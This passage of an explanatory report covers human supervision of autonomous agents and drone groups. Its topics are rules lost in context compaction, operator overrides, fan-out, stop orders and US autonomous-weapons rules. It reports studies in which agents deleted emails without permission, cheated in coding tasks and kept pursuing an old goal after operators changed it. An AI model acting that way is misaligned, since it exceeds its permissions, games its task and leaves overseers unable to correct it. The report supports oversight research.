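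*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation 100 times with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was repeated. In at least one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

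*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shorter text from the effect of missing rules. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full text or a summary that kept them, but did in 87 percent of trials when the summary omitted them. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that a summary deletes from rules that remain in a long text but receive less of the model's attention. A deleted rule has to be recovered from a copy kept elsewhere.

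How often summaries omit rules depends on the model and the task. In a broader test by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of rules, but the researchers used mostly small or openly available models and usually placed the rule at the start of a very long text. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied more capable models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) and found that 81 percent of the constraints in 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. That figure is probably a better guide to everyday use.

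Summaries lost 6.2 percent of requirements about what to build, but 36.8 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. An instruction to "search the whole valley" would therefore probably survive summarization more often than "never fly north of the ridge".

Summaries also omit more over time, because each one builds on the last. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software explicitly asked the models to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. But when agents cheated, they began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

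Wang and colleagues tested a simple remedy. A small language model reads only what the user writes, copies any lasting rules into a separate register, and adds the register to every summary. This method kept more than 90 percent of the rules, and the main model's answers followed them on 93 to 96 percent of test questions, up from about 54 percent.

A register doesn't show whether an agent is still following the rules. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an initial plan can't ensure that the agent follows them, and that a final check may come after much of the effort has been wasted. It proposes a second agent that watches for drift and corrects it during the work. For the bridge, a check at 15:00 would be too late if the walker had crossed at 14:40.

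### Structured Authority Injection

*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also keeps the operator's instructions outside the ordinary conversation, but the operator enters them in a form instead of relying on a model to find them. The system uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. Normally the model calls the tools, but here only the operator's interface can call the ones that create instructions, which Tran and colleagues call overrides. The model can read the overrides but cannot change or delete them.

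| Type of override | What it expresses | Example in the valley | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A limit, either hard or soft | Hard: keep one aircraft within 200 metres of the bridge | When the operator lifts it, or when the job it applies to is complete |
| Priority | The urgency of one task or a whole class of tasks | Treat the possible campsite as priority 5 | When the task or class is complete |
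| Strategy | A way of coordinating the group | Keep the searchers in separate strips | After a set number of planning cycles, or at the end of the mission |

Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. The bridge constraint should therefore keep its aircraft even if the operator gives the campsite the highest priority. Within a type, a newer override replaces an older one about the same robot or task. In each planning cycle, the software takes these steps:

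1. If the operator has submitted an override, check the sender's credentials and the form. Return any error to the operator, so that the model never sees a faulty override.
2. Add a valid override to the list and remove the one it replaces.
3. Sort the list into constraints, priorities and strategies.
4. Give the model its general instructions, the sorted list, the current state of the world and the history, in that order.
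5. Let the model assign the work.
6. Remove constraints and priorities whose job is complete, and take one cycle off each strategy with a limited life. Remove a strategy when it has no cycles left.

The paper's expiry rules are not entirely consistent. According to one passage, constraints last until the operator lifts them, but the algorithm also removes them when the job they apply to is complete. Automatic removal would suit a bridge watch that should end with the search. But if the software had attached the ridge limit to the same search, the limit would also disappear before the aircraft had flown home.

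The system also does not enforce its "hard" constraints. The software controls who may write the list and in what order the overrides appear, but the algorithm does not check the model's assignments against them. The model can therefore still send the aircraft away despite the bridge constraint. The method protects the wording of the operator's goal, but enforcing the goal would require a separate check, such as a filter below the planner.

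#### Nine models in eight scenarios

Tran and colleagues tested nine language models that assigned tasks to simulated robots. Each model ran each scenario five times with overrides and five times without. The table shows how many models had a higher or lower success rate with overrides.

| Scenario | Override | Rose | Fell | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent medical task far away | Priority | 1 | 0 | Claude Haiku, 0.75 to 1.00 |
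| Robots must spread out | Strategy | 1 | 1 | GPT-OSS-20B, 0.00 to 1.00; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.00 to 0.50 |
| Urgent task and spreading out | Both | 1 | 0 | GPT-OSS-20B, 0.20 to 1.00 |
| New search task appears late | Priority | 6 | 2 | ASI1, 0.80 to 0.00; GPT-OSS-20B, 0.80 to 0.17 |
| Urgent task in a sealed room | Constraint | 4 | 0 | Three models, 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Robots with different abilities | Constraint | 1 | 3 | GPT-OSS-20B, 0.63 to 1.00 |
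| Narrow corridor | Strategy | 2 | 4 | Llama 3.3, 0.43 to 0.00; GPT-4o, 1.00 to 0.57 |
| Tasks that need several robots | Strategy | 2 | 3 | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, 0.00 to 1.00; ASI1, 1.00 to 0.00 |

Success rose in 18 of the 71 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. Tran and colleagues excluded one run, in which DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before it assigned any work, but an operator would have to count that run as a failure.

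Overrides helped most clearly in the sealed room, where a model without one could keep a robot waiting for a task it would never reach. Results were worst in the narrow corridor, perhaps because the override added another demand to a plan that was already hard to coordinate. In the corridor, overrides reduced the text GPT-4o processed by 38 percent, the largest saving Tran and colleagues report, but its success rate also fell. A model's size and developer did not predict whether it would benefit, so a team would have to test its own model before relying on the method.

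A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the models without overrides were given only the state of the simulated world, and never the operator's information in any form. The test therefore shows what happens when a model is told, for example, that a room is sealed, but it does not show that a typed override works better than an ordinary sentence with the same information. Tran and colleagues also did not directly measure whether operators' instructions lose influence over time, which is one of the problems their method is meant to solve.

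Several of the models were old by October 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Newer models might handle the extra instructions better, or the instructions might help them less because they make fewer of the original mistakes.

### When a goal should give way

Keeping a goal in force can also do harm if the reason for it has gone. Suppose aircraft 2 sees the walker fall into the river and drift away from the bridge. A hard constraint would keep the aircraft circling the empty bridge, while the lower value of 5 would let it follow the walker, as the operator would want.

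One of Menon and colleagues' tests shows how hard it can be to tell drift from good judgement. They told agents in a simulated emergency room to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths among the critically ill put pressure on the agents to treat the most severe cases first. The test counted agents that gave in as having drifted. These agents had failed to follow the operator's instructions, but many people would prefer their decision.

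But letting the planner decide when a goal is out of date would bring back the original problem. The planner might be right about the river and wrong about the campsite, and an operator who finds the bridge unwatched can't tell which has happened. It is better for the planner to report the conflict and ask the operator what to do. The operator can also agree to exceptions in advance, such as "leave the bridge if you can see the walker".

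Agents must also drop a goal when the operator changes it. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then told them to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the Claude version with extended reasoning usually switched. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more resistant to drift may also be harder to correct. A test of whether agents keep to a goal should therefore include a change of goal, because otherwise an agent that ignores the operator's new instructions would still score well.

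An expiry time limits how long an outdated goal can do harm. If the bridge watch expires every 20 minutes, the operator must decide each time whether it still makes sense. Five such goals would produce only 15 renewal requests an hour, but people can renew goals as carelessly as they approve plans. A request is more useful if it includes information that helps the operator decide, such as when a camera last recorded the bridge and what else the aircraft could be doing.

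A strategy override that lasts for three planning cycles lasts 30 seconds if the software replans every ten seconds, and six minutes if it replans every two minutes. An operator thinking about a walker and a bridge would probably find it easier to use a clock time or an event, such as "until the search ends".

The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Permission to track a person should probably lapse, because the aircraft would otherwise keep a permission nobody had confirmed. The ridge limit should stay in force until somebody lifts it. What should happen to the bridge watch is less clear, since the radio link may fail just as the walker approaches. The operator could choose in advance to extend the watch once for another 20 minutes, after which the aircraft would return with whatever pictures it had.

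## Can one person keep track of a group and step in in time?

Even when rules protect a goal, someone must notice when the rules fail and have time to act. An operator can watch a single aircraft continuously, but an operator with four leaves at least three unwatched at any moment.

### The fan-out model

Fan-out, the number of agents or groups one operator can supervise effectively, reflects the leverage that robots give to a person's attention, as Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out*. The usual estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Then

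FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each aircraft in the valley searches well for 240 seconds after an instruction (the neglect time), and each instruction takes 60 seconds (the interaction time). While the first aircraft works alone, the operator has time to instruct four others, so one operator can handle 240/60 + 1 = 5 aircraft, a number called the fan-out. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out to 9. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, so in this model a designer can raise fan-out with either a more autonomous robot or a quicker interface.

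The formula assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft at exactly the right moment. In practice an aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In slides for a systems engineering course, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, call the first delay queue wait and the second situational awareness wait. A simple correction adds the average wait, W, to the interaction time:

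FO = NT/(IT + W) + 1

If an aircraft typically spends 20 seconds in the queue and 40 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out in the valley falls from 5 to 3 (240/120 + 1).

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that, in a simulation of identical, independent aircraft, accounting for the time aircraft spend waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number one person could control by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had lost awareness of the situation. Management by exception should reduce waiting because the aircraft act without needing approval, but the operator still has to notice when something is wrong. Even under management by exception, waits caused by lost awareness alone cut predicted capacity by 36 percent.

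The longest wait can also be much longer than the average. If a gust disturbs all four aircraft at once and each needs a minute of attention, the last one waits three minutes. This is one reason to give an operator fewer vehicles than the formula allows. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment on teams of operators with a simulation, and their results suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

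Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one person can manage depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves. Their experiments suggest that it may also depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. In two studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants reported its colour and their workload.

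A swarm of a given size tended to feel like more work after a slightly larger swarm, and less work after a slightly smaller one. These effects disappeared when the size changed by eight drones or more. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large change resets the operator's mental state, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They had predicted that larger changes would produce larger deviations in workload. Spotting a missing drone is also a task software could do. The studies therefore support the idea that perceived workload depends on the previous swarm's size more strongly than they support Hunt and colleagues' suggestion that designers might change swarm sizes abruptly.

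### Telling the operator where to look

If operators attend to the wrong vehicle, software could choose which one to attend to. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* with a simulated search of a building. The operator had eight minutes to send robots in, help them pick up objects and get them out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

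Sixteen people first did the task with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. With eight robots, people could have left two outside and matched their six-robot score, but only three did. Most sent in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

Crandall and colleagues used the data to model the whole system and search for a better order in which to attend to the robots. The best order gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes, and the model predicted it would add almost three points to the average score. Twelve new people then supervised eight robots in three ways.

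| Mode | Who chose the next robot | Choices that matched the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator, without advice | About 50 percent |
| Guided | The operator, with suggested robots highlighted | About 60 percent |
| Auto | The software, when the operator pressed "Next" | Over 95 percent |

The predicted improvement did not appear. Scores did not differ significantly between the modes, and the average was lowest in Auto. People took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot in Auto than in Manual, partly because they first had to work out the situation of a robot they had not chosen. The model's predictions were based on this time staying the same. The original predictions were also wrong because a computer upgrade between the two studies had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which shortened the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15.

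Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. Eight of the 12 participants liked Guided best, and several said that it drew their attention to robots they might have missed. But Guided did not produce significantly better scores either, and participants reported a lower workload in Auto. The main argument for guidance is that the model easily went wrong, and operators who can ignore bad advice are less exposed to the model's errors.

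### One supervisor underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, whose final was in 2021, tested single-operator control outside the laboratory. Teams of robots had to search tunnels, urban structures and caves for objects such as backpacks and helmets, and report their positions. Only one person per team could command the robots or see their data, and radio contact was unreliable.

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot. It replaced a crew member who had read out a paper checklist, according to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022). An early version reminded the supervisor what to do next, but a person still had to start most tasks and confirm the results, so using Copilot also meant extra interactions for the supervisor. The team then automated more of the work. For four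 robots, Copilot scheduled about 60 setup and deployment tasks, updated the schedule about every 1.5 seconds and retried tasks that failed. The supervisor still made a go or no-go decision before each robot entered the course.

Copilot also extended some deadlines when it found no schedule that met them all, and it notified the supervisor in critical cases. That may be reasonable for setup tasks, but for a goal like the bridge watch, an operator needs to prevent the system from loosening limits without notice.

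In one run of the final event, the team sent in six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the earlier Urban Circuit, without Copilot, it had needed more than five and a half minutes per robot on average. The new interface also reduced the time to review a possible find from about 90 seconds to a target of 15. The team could therefore lower the threshold for reporting finds and have the supervisor check nearly six times as many in the same time. In terms of the fan-out model, the designers cut interaction time and used the time saved to check more finds instead of adding robots.

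The comparison cannot show how much Copilot contributed, because it covers only a few runs and the team had also changed its planner, interface and procedures and gained experience in the meantime. Kaufmann and colleagues also did not measure the supervisor's workload. They had deployed up to 11 vehicles in tests but preferred to use at most six in the competition, largely because more robots could have overloaded the radio network.

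Team CSIRO Data61, which came second, let its robots divide tasks by auction. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* how the operator influenced the auction by drawing regions on a map. Tasks in a high-priority region always came before others, whatever their reward. One kind of region also covered any tunnels that robots later discovered beyond it. At one point the operator suspected a large unexplored area to the right, so he gave the left-hand passages low priority and the right-hand ones high priority. A robot followed these priorities and found a large cave.

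The team's records from the final show how much of the hour each ground robot worked without help.

| Robot | Default tasks without intervention | Tasks the operator had set or prioritised | Direct commands or remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| Bluey (legged) | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Bingo (legged) | 11% | 73% | 17% |

Goal-setting worked much as its designers intended for both legged robots, but Bear needed direct control 72 percent of the time. After Bingo lost contact about 20 minutes into the run, and Bluey later, the operator steered Bear by waypoints to act as a radio relay and try to reach them. Bear had little neglect time left, and an operator could not manage many robots like it. One person supervised the team successfully partly because the other robots could be left alone while the operator attended to Bear.

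### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns on US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual reality headset used a model of the town to direct the vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

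The commander typically loaded a prewritten mission plan, released its phases one at a time and then ordered extra "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby and swap in a fresh drone when another's battery ran low. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, the analogy that also inspired the Playbook.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a noise meter recorded the surroundings. An algorithm combined these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates fell in the overload range. That is impressive for shifts of up to three and a half hours, but several facts limit what follows from it:

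- There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system.
- The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload came from a model of a different task.
- The noise meter often stopped working, and the researchers filled the gaps with values drawn from its good readings.
- Both commanders shared control in the shift with the most real vehicles, 140 in all.

One commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to pick vehicles. He had to launch only the simulated drones in a shift that also included real ones, and a mistake could have endangered safety staff near the real drones. Another bad moment came when position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and he said, "We were flying blind." In both cases, he was limited less by the number of robots than by losing the automation or information that had let him treat them as groups.

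The single operator had help from other people, who swapped batteries, watched for hazards and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of an OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles. In that team, the commander planned the mission but did not command the swarm directly. A separate swarm operator was also responsible for maintaining awareness and recommending tactics. One person can issue such a swarm's orders, but an army that assigned only one person to it would leave most of the other jobs undone.

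### Why people miss a departure from a goal

An operator with a low workload can still miss a problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch for rare failures, but even a motivated person finds it hard to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens. When a failure does occur, the situation is likely to be unusual, and the operator has had little recent practice.

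Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. A good planner does this routinely. If an aircraft is slowly losing power, the planner reassigns its strips to the others one by one, and the search stays on schedule until the others have no spare capacity. Better compensation therefore delays the operator's discovery of the failure.

An operator who only monitors is said to be "out of the loop" in a second sense, that of lacking awareness rather than authority. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that these operators detect failures later, take in information more passively and need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but it makes recovery worse when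 the automation fails.

Another cause is mode errors, in which someone gives a machine a command meant for one mode while it is in another. Investigators of the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg considered it likely that the crew had wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where entering "33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as a 3.3-degree descent.

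A group creates more opportunities for such errors because its members can be in different modes. Suppose the operator drags the circle on the map closer to the bridge, believing that aircraft 2 is on watch. But aircraft 2 has left to refuel, so the software saves the new circle for the next watch. The map shows the circle where the operator put it, although no aircraft is over the bridge.

A departure from a goal is especially easy to miss because it can happen without a fault. When aircraft 2 widened its circle, its engine, camera and radio all worked, so a fault alarm would not have sounded. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a military planning system that reorders priorities. New intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent can lead to the same change, and a commander who sees only the new priorities cannot tell which caused it.

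### What the display should show

To notice when vehicles depart from the goal, the operator needs to see the goal and evidence about whether the vehicles are meeting it. To judge the departure, the operator also needs to know the reason for any change.

| The operator wants to know | A display that would not help | A display that would |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | "Task 2" | "Keep one aircraft over the bridge until the search ends" |
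| Are the aircraft meeting it? | An aircraft symbol near the bridge | "No picture of the bridge for 8 minutes" |
| What changed? | A new route on the map | "Circle widened at 14:31" |
| Why? | "Plan improved by 12 percent" | "Strip 9 was late, and the planner counts 600 metres as over the bridge" |
| How long is there to act? | Nothing | "Next pass over the bridge in 3 minutes" |

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display of this kind for teams of language-model agents. The software turns a request into a hierarchy of goals, which the user can correct before work begins. Each goal has conditions for success that a program can check. During the work, the display shows progress towards the goals and hides the agents' individual steps unless the user asks for them.

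If two goals conflict, as when a flight lands too late for an evening show, the display marks both and suggests fixes, with the predicted risk and cost of each. Only the affected parts of the work pause while the user decides. In the valley, the other aircraft would keep searching during a dispute about the bridge.

OrchVis also gives each goal a satisfaction score:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

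where λ sets the weight of the soft constraints. This number alone could mislead an operator. Take a search with two hard constraints, the bridge watch and the ridge limit, and two soft ones, the deadline and fuel economy, and let λ be 0.5. A plan that abandons the bridge but meets both soft constraints scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A plan that meets both hard constraints and neither soft one also scores 1. OrchVis avoids the confusion by reporting separately whether the goal has been achieved, and a display should give that answer more prominence than the score.

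The check can catch only the departures its conditions cover, so for the bridge watch it should test what the camera has recorded as well as where the aircraft is. Zhou had not yet tested OrchVis with users, so it is still unclear whether people would notice more departures with it.

In practice, operators seem to benefit from knowing why robots choose their tasks. CSIRO Data61's operator sometimes drew a priority region that did not quite cover the intended area, so robots chose tasks he had not meant them to. The display showed no reason for these choices, so he had to guess. Chen and colleagues recommend an optional layer that shows whether each choice resulted from a region, a manual order or a conflict between robots. Making it optional is sensible because greater transparency can add mental work, although it tends to improve awareness and performance, according to Richard and colleagues.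 They also report that an explanation can increase over-reliance just by making a decision sound plausible.

Richard and colleagues use "supervisability" for the broader property that a display supports. An operator can supervise a system only with a usable picture of what it is doing and will probably do next, the authority to intervene, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch. Having a person in the loop does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In one of their scenarios, a system continuously reassigns military tasks, so its output determines how much each officer must check, and the time to intervene is shortest when the fighting is most intense. They recommend recording how often officers reject recommendations, and why, because near-universal approval means the system is effectively making the decisions.

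A review of 240 documented testing practices did not assess whether any of them could show that a person can supervise a system. Showing that would require experiments with people, and the results would hold only as long as the system kept behaving as it did in the test. A buyer can therefore ask a supplier for evidence that an operator can supervise the system, but there is no agreed test for this yet.

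### What "stop" means in the air

Once operators notice a problem, they need an order that works for that type of vehicle. A ground robot can usually brake and wait, but an aircraft has to do something else.

| Order | What the aircraft does | When it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A winged aircraft circles, and a multirotor hovers | The battery is low, or another aircraft needs the space |
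| Return | Flies back to the launch area | Its route crosses others, or it lacks the power to get there |
| Land here | Descends where it is | There are people, trees or water below |
| Cut the motors | Falls | Almost always, unless flying on would be worse |

In the OFFSET swarm, the commander could point at a vehicle and choose "Stop" or "return to launch" from a short menu. A stopped drone hovered on a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so it soon needed another order or an automatic return. Sending a whole swarm home at once can cause collisions. The OFFSET planners separated drones by region to reduce that risk on the way to and from the launch area, and a group return order would need similar separation by height, route or time.

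A system-level stop must also reach the planner. If the operator halts aircraft 3 because its strip has become dangerous, the planner may treat the strip as unfinished work and send aircraft 4. An auction can have the same effect, since other robots may bid for a task the operator has taken away from one of them. The operator therefore needs one order to stop a particular aircraft, another to prevent any aircraft from doing a task, and a third to halt everything, including replanning. The third order avoids the queue in the fan-out model because the operator can stop all four aircraft at once instead of one by one.

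Operators need to take particular care with a swarm whose members hold a pattern by reacting to one another. If an order stops only some members, the others may crowd around them or scatter.

### When the order cannot get through

Underground robots often have no contact with the operator. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how CoSTAR's robots continued with full autonomy beyond radio range, then returned to the network or a meeting point to exchange information. CSIRO Data61's operator could set how long a robot might stay out of contact and a final deadline for bringing back its data. A longer limit allowed deeper exploration but left the operator with older information.

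The limit also determines how long a stop order can take to arrive. If a robot may stay out of contact for ten minutes, an order sent just after it loses contact may not reach it until ten minutes later. Anything that must stop sooner needs an onboard rule, such as a boundary the robot may not cross or a permission that expires.

The safe fallback when a vehicle loses its link depends on the task as well as the vehicle. A robot mapping an empty tunnel can reasonably carry on, but an aircraft following a person probably should not. Returning home suits most drones in open country, but a drone acting as the radio relay for others would cut them off too if it left. Designers therefore have to choose fallbacks for the group as a whole. Otherwise, four aircraft whose individual fallbacks are safe could still meet at the same height over the launch area.

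The operator needs to know at once when contact with a robot is lost. CSIRO Data61's robots sent spoken warnings about errors. Messages that had failed to arrive played when a robot reconnected, and the operator began to treat this burst of old messages as a sign that the robot was back. Chen and colleagues recommend a dedicated sound for losing or regaining contact.

### How long a stop takes

Pressing the button is only one part of an intervention. Suppose an aircraft 600 metres south of the ridge turns north by mistake and flies towards it at 15 metres per second. It will reach the ridge in 40 seconds.

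| Step | Normal link | Position reports 30 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| The turn appears on the display | 2 s | 30 s |
| The operator notices | 15 s | 15 s |
| The operator works out what is wrong | 10 s | 10 s |
| The operator enters the order | 5 s | 5 s |
| The order reaches the aircraft | 1 s | 1 s |
| The aircraft turns away | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **38 s** | **66 s** |

With a normal link, the aircraft turns back with about 30 metres to spare. With the half-minute delay that the OFFSET commander experienced, it goes about 390 metres too far. A faster stop button would save at most a few seconds in either case. Better alerts could save more, because the operator takes 25 seconds to notice and understand the problem. Only a limit enforced on board would reliably keep the aircraft from going too far.

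Software agents have similar delays. An agent could send many messages or delete many files before someone notices a problem and a halt order takes effect. Stopping its output also does not undo its earlier actions or end a program it has started elsewhere.

An operator also needs to know whether an order has been carried out. "Stop sent" confirms only that the order was sent. In the valley, a more useful message would be "3 of 4 aircraft holding. Aircraft 3 out of contact since 14:41, due to return at 14:51." The operator would know which aircraft was still flying the old plan, and for how long.

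## What do laws and military rules require of the operator's control?

Laws and military rules require that a person can judge, oversee or intervene, but they rarely mention goals or planning software. Designers therefore have to work out what these requirements mean when the operator approves a goal and software chooses the steps.

The best-known rule for weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the four aircraft in the valley even if the U.S. military flew them.

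### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and don't have to control it manually.

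A goal with a deadline and a boundary answers most of those questions. The directive is therefore compatible with goal-based control in principle, and its more specific duties matter more to a designer:

- The weapon must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.
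- The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must also give feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- If a weapon counts as "operator-supervised", the operator must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The first duty resembles Miller's rule that software must report when it cannot achieve a goal, but it is stricter because the weapon must not continue in the meantime. The third duty depends on time as well as controls, because a stop order can arrive too late.

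### Particular targets and kinds of target

Suppose an operator commanding a group of armed drones wants to destroy enemy radars mounted on trucks. The operator could study pictures and select three particular trucks, or outline an area and order the drones to destroy any radar truck inside it by 16:00. Both orders are goals, but the directive treats them differently.

With the first order, the drones act as a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. With the second order, the software selects the trucks, so the drones are an autonomous weapon, even if the operator can watch and override them.

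| What the planner changes after approval | Operator selected three trucks | Operator approved any radar truck in the area |
|---|---|---|
| A different drone makes the attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| The drones attack in a different order | Allowed | Allowed |
| A fourth truck appears, and the planner adds it | The operator must select it first | Allowed, if the weapon has approval for such use |
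| The attack would run past 16:00 | The drones must stop or ask | The drones must stop or ask |
| The drone watching for civilians joins the attack | Depends on whether the watch was a limit on the attack | Depends on whether the watch was a limit on the attack |

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a base against incoming missiles or other objects when there is little time to respond. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Defense Department to report such waivers, as recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

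The directive also covers changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests. Testers must identify any new "operating states", and if the order in which states can follow one another has changed, the whole system may need to be tested again. This approach resembles the discrete-event model of the valley aircraft and could have the same gap, because a large change of plan that involves no new state would not prompt another test.

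### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks, and asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had concluded in March that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Its main evidence was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens.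 That dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid, so it is only indirect evidence of what the Pentagon will require of its own operators.

Congress has been working on the same rules, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would specify what human judgment requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and fall back on manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

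The House committee's draft is less detailed but would reach further into planning. It would extend the rules to software that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including operational planning software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planners had used such software in the war with Iran and that they now ask it what to attack, with what, and how to organise the strike. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

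Either change would affect goal-based control more than another definition of "appropriate" would. A planner that only reorders targets determines what the operator is asked to approve, even though it may look like office software. The Pentagon's planned drone orchestrators could fall under the House rule for the same reason.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller change, which is to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. This can easily happen because, as in the truck example, the same drones belong in different categories depending on how the operator phrases the order.

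### What does a line on a map authorise?

In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it, relying on a map drawn by a person. That person had at least decided where the drone could work. Whether they had also authorised that particular strike depends on what they knew about the area.

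Some missiles find their target only after launch. The US directive, which does not bind Sweden, still counts them as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile can detect only targets the operator has selected. By the same reasoning, an operator who identifies a vehicle and draws a tight line around it has chosen the target, but if the operator outlines a square kilometre without knowing what is there, the software chooses the target within that limit.

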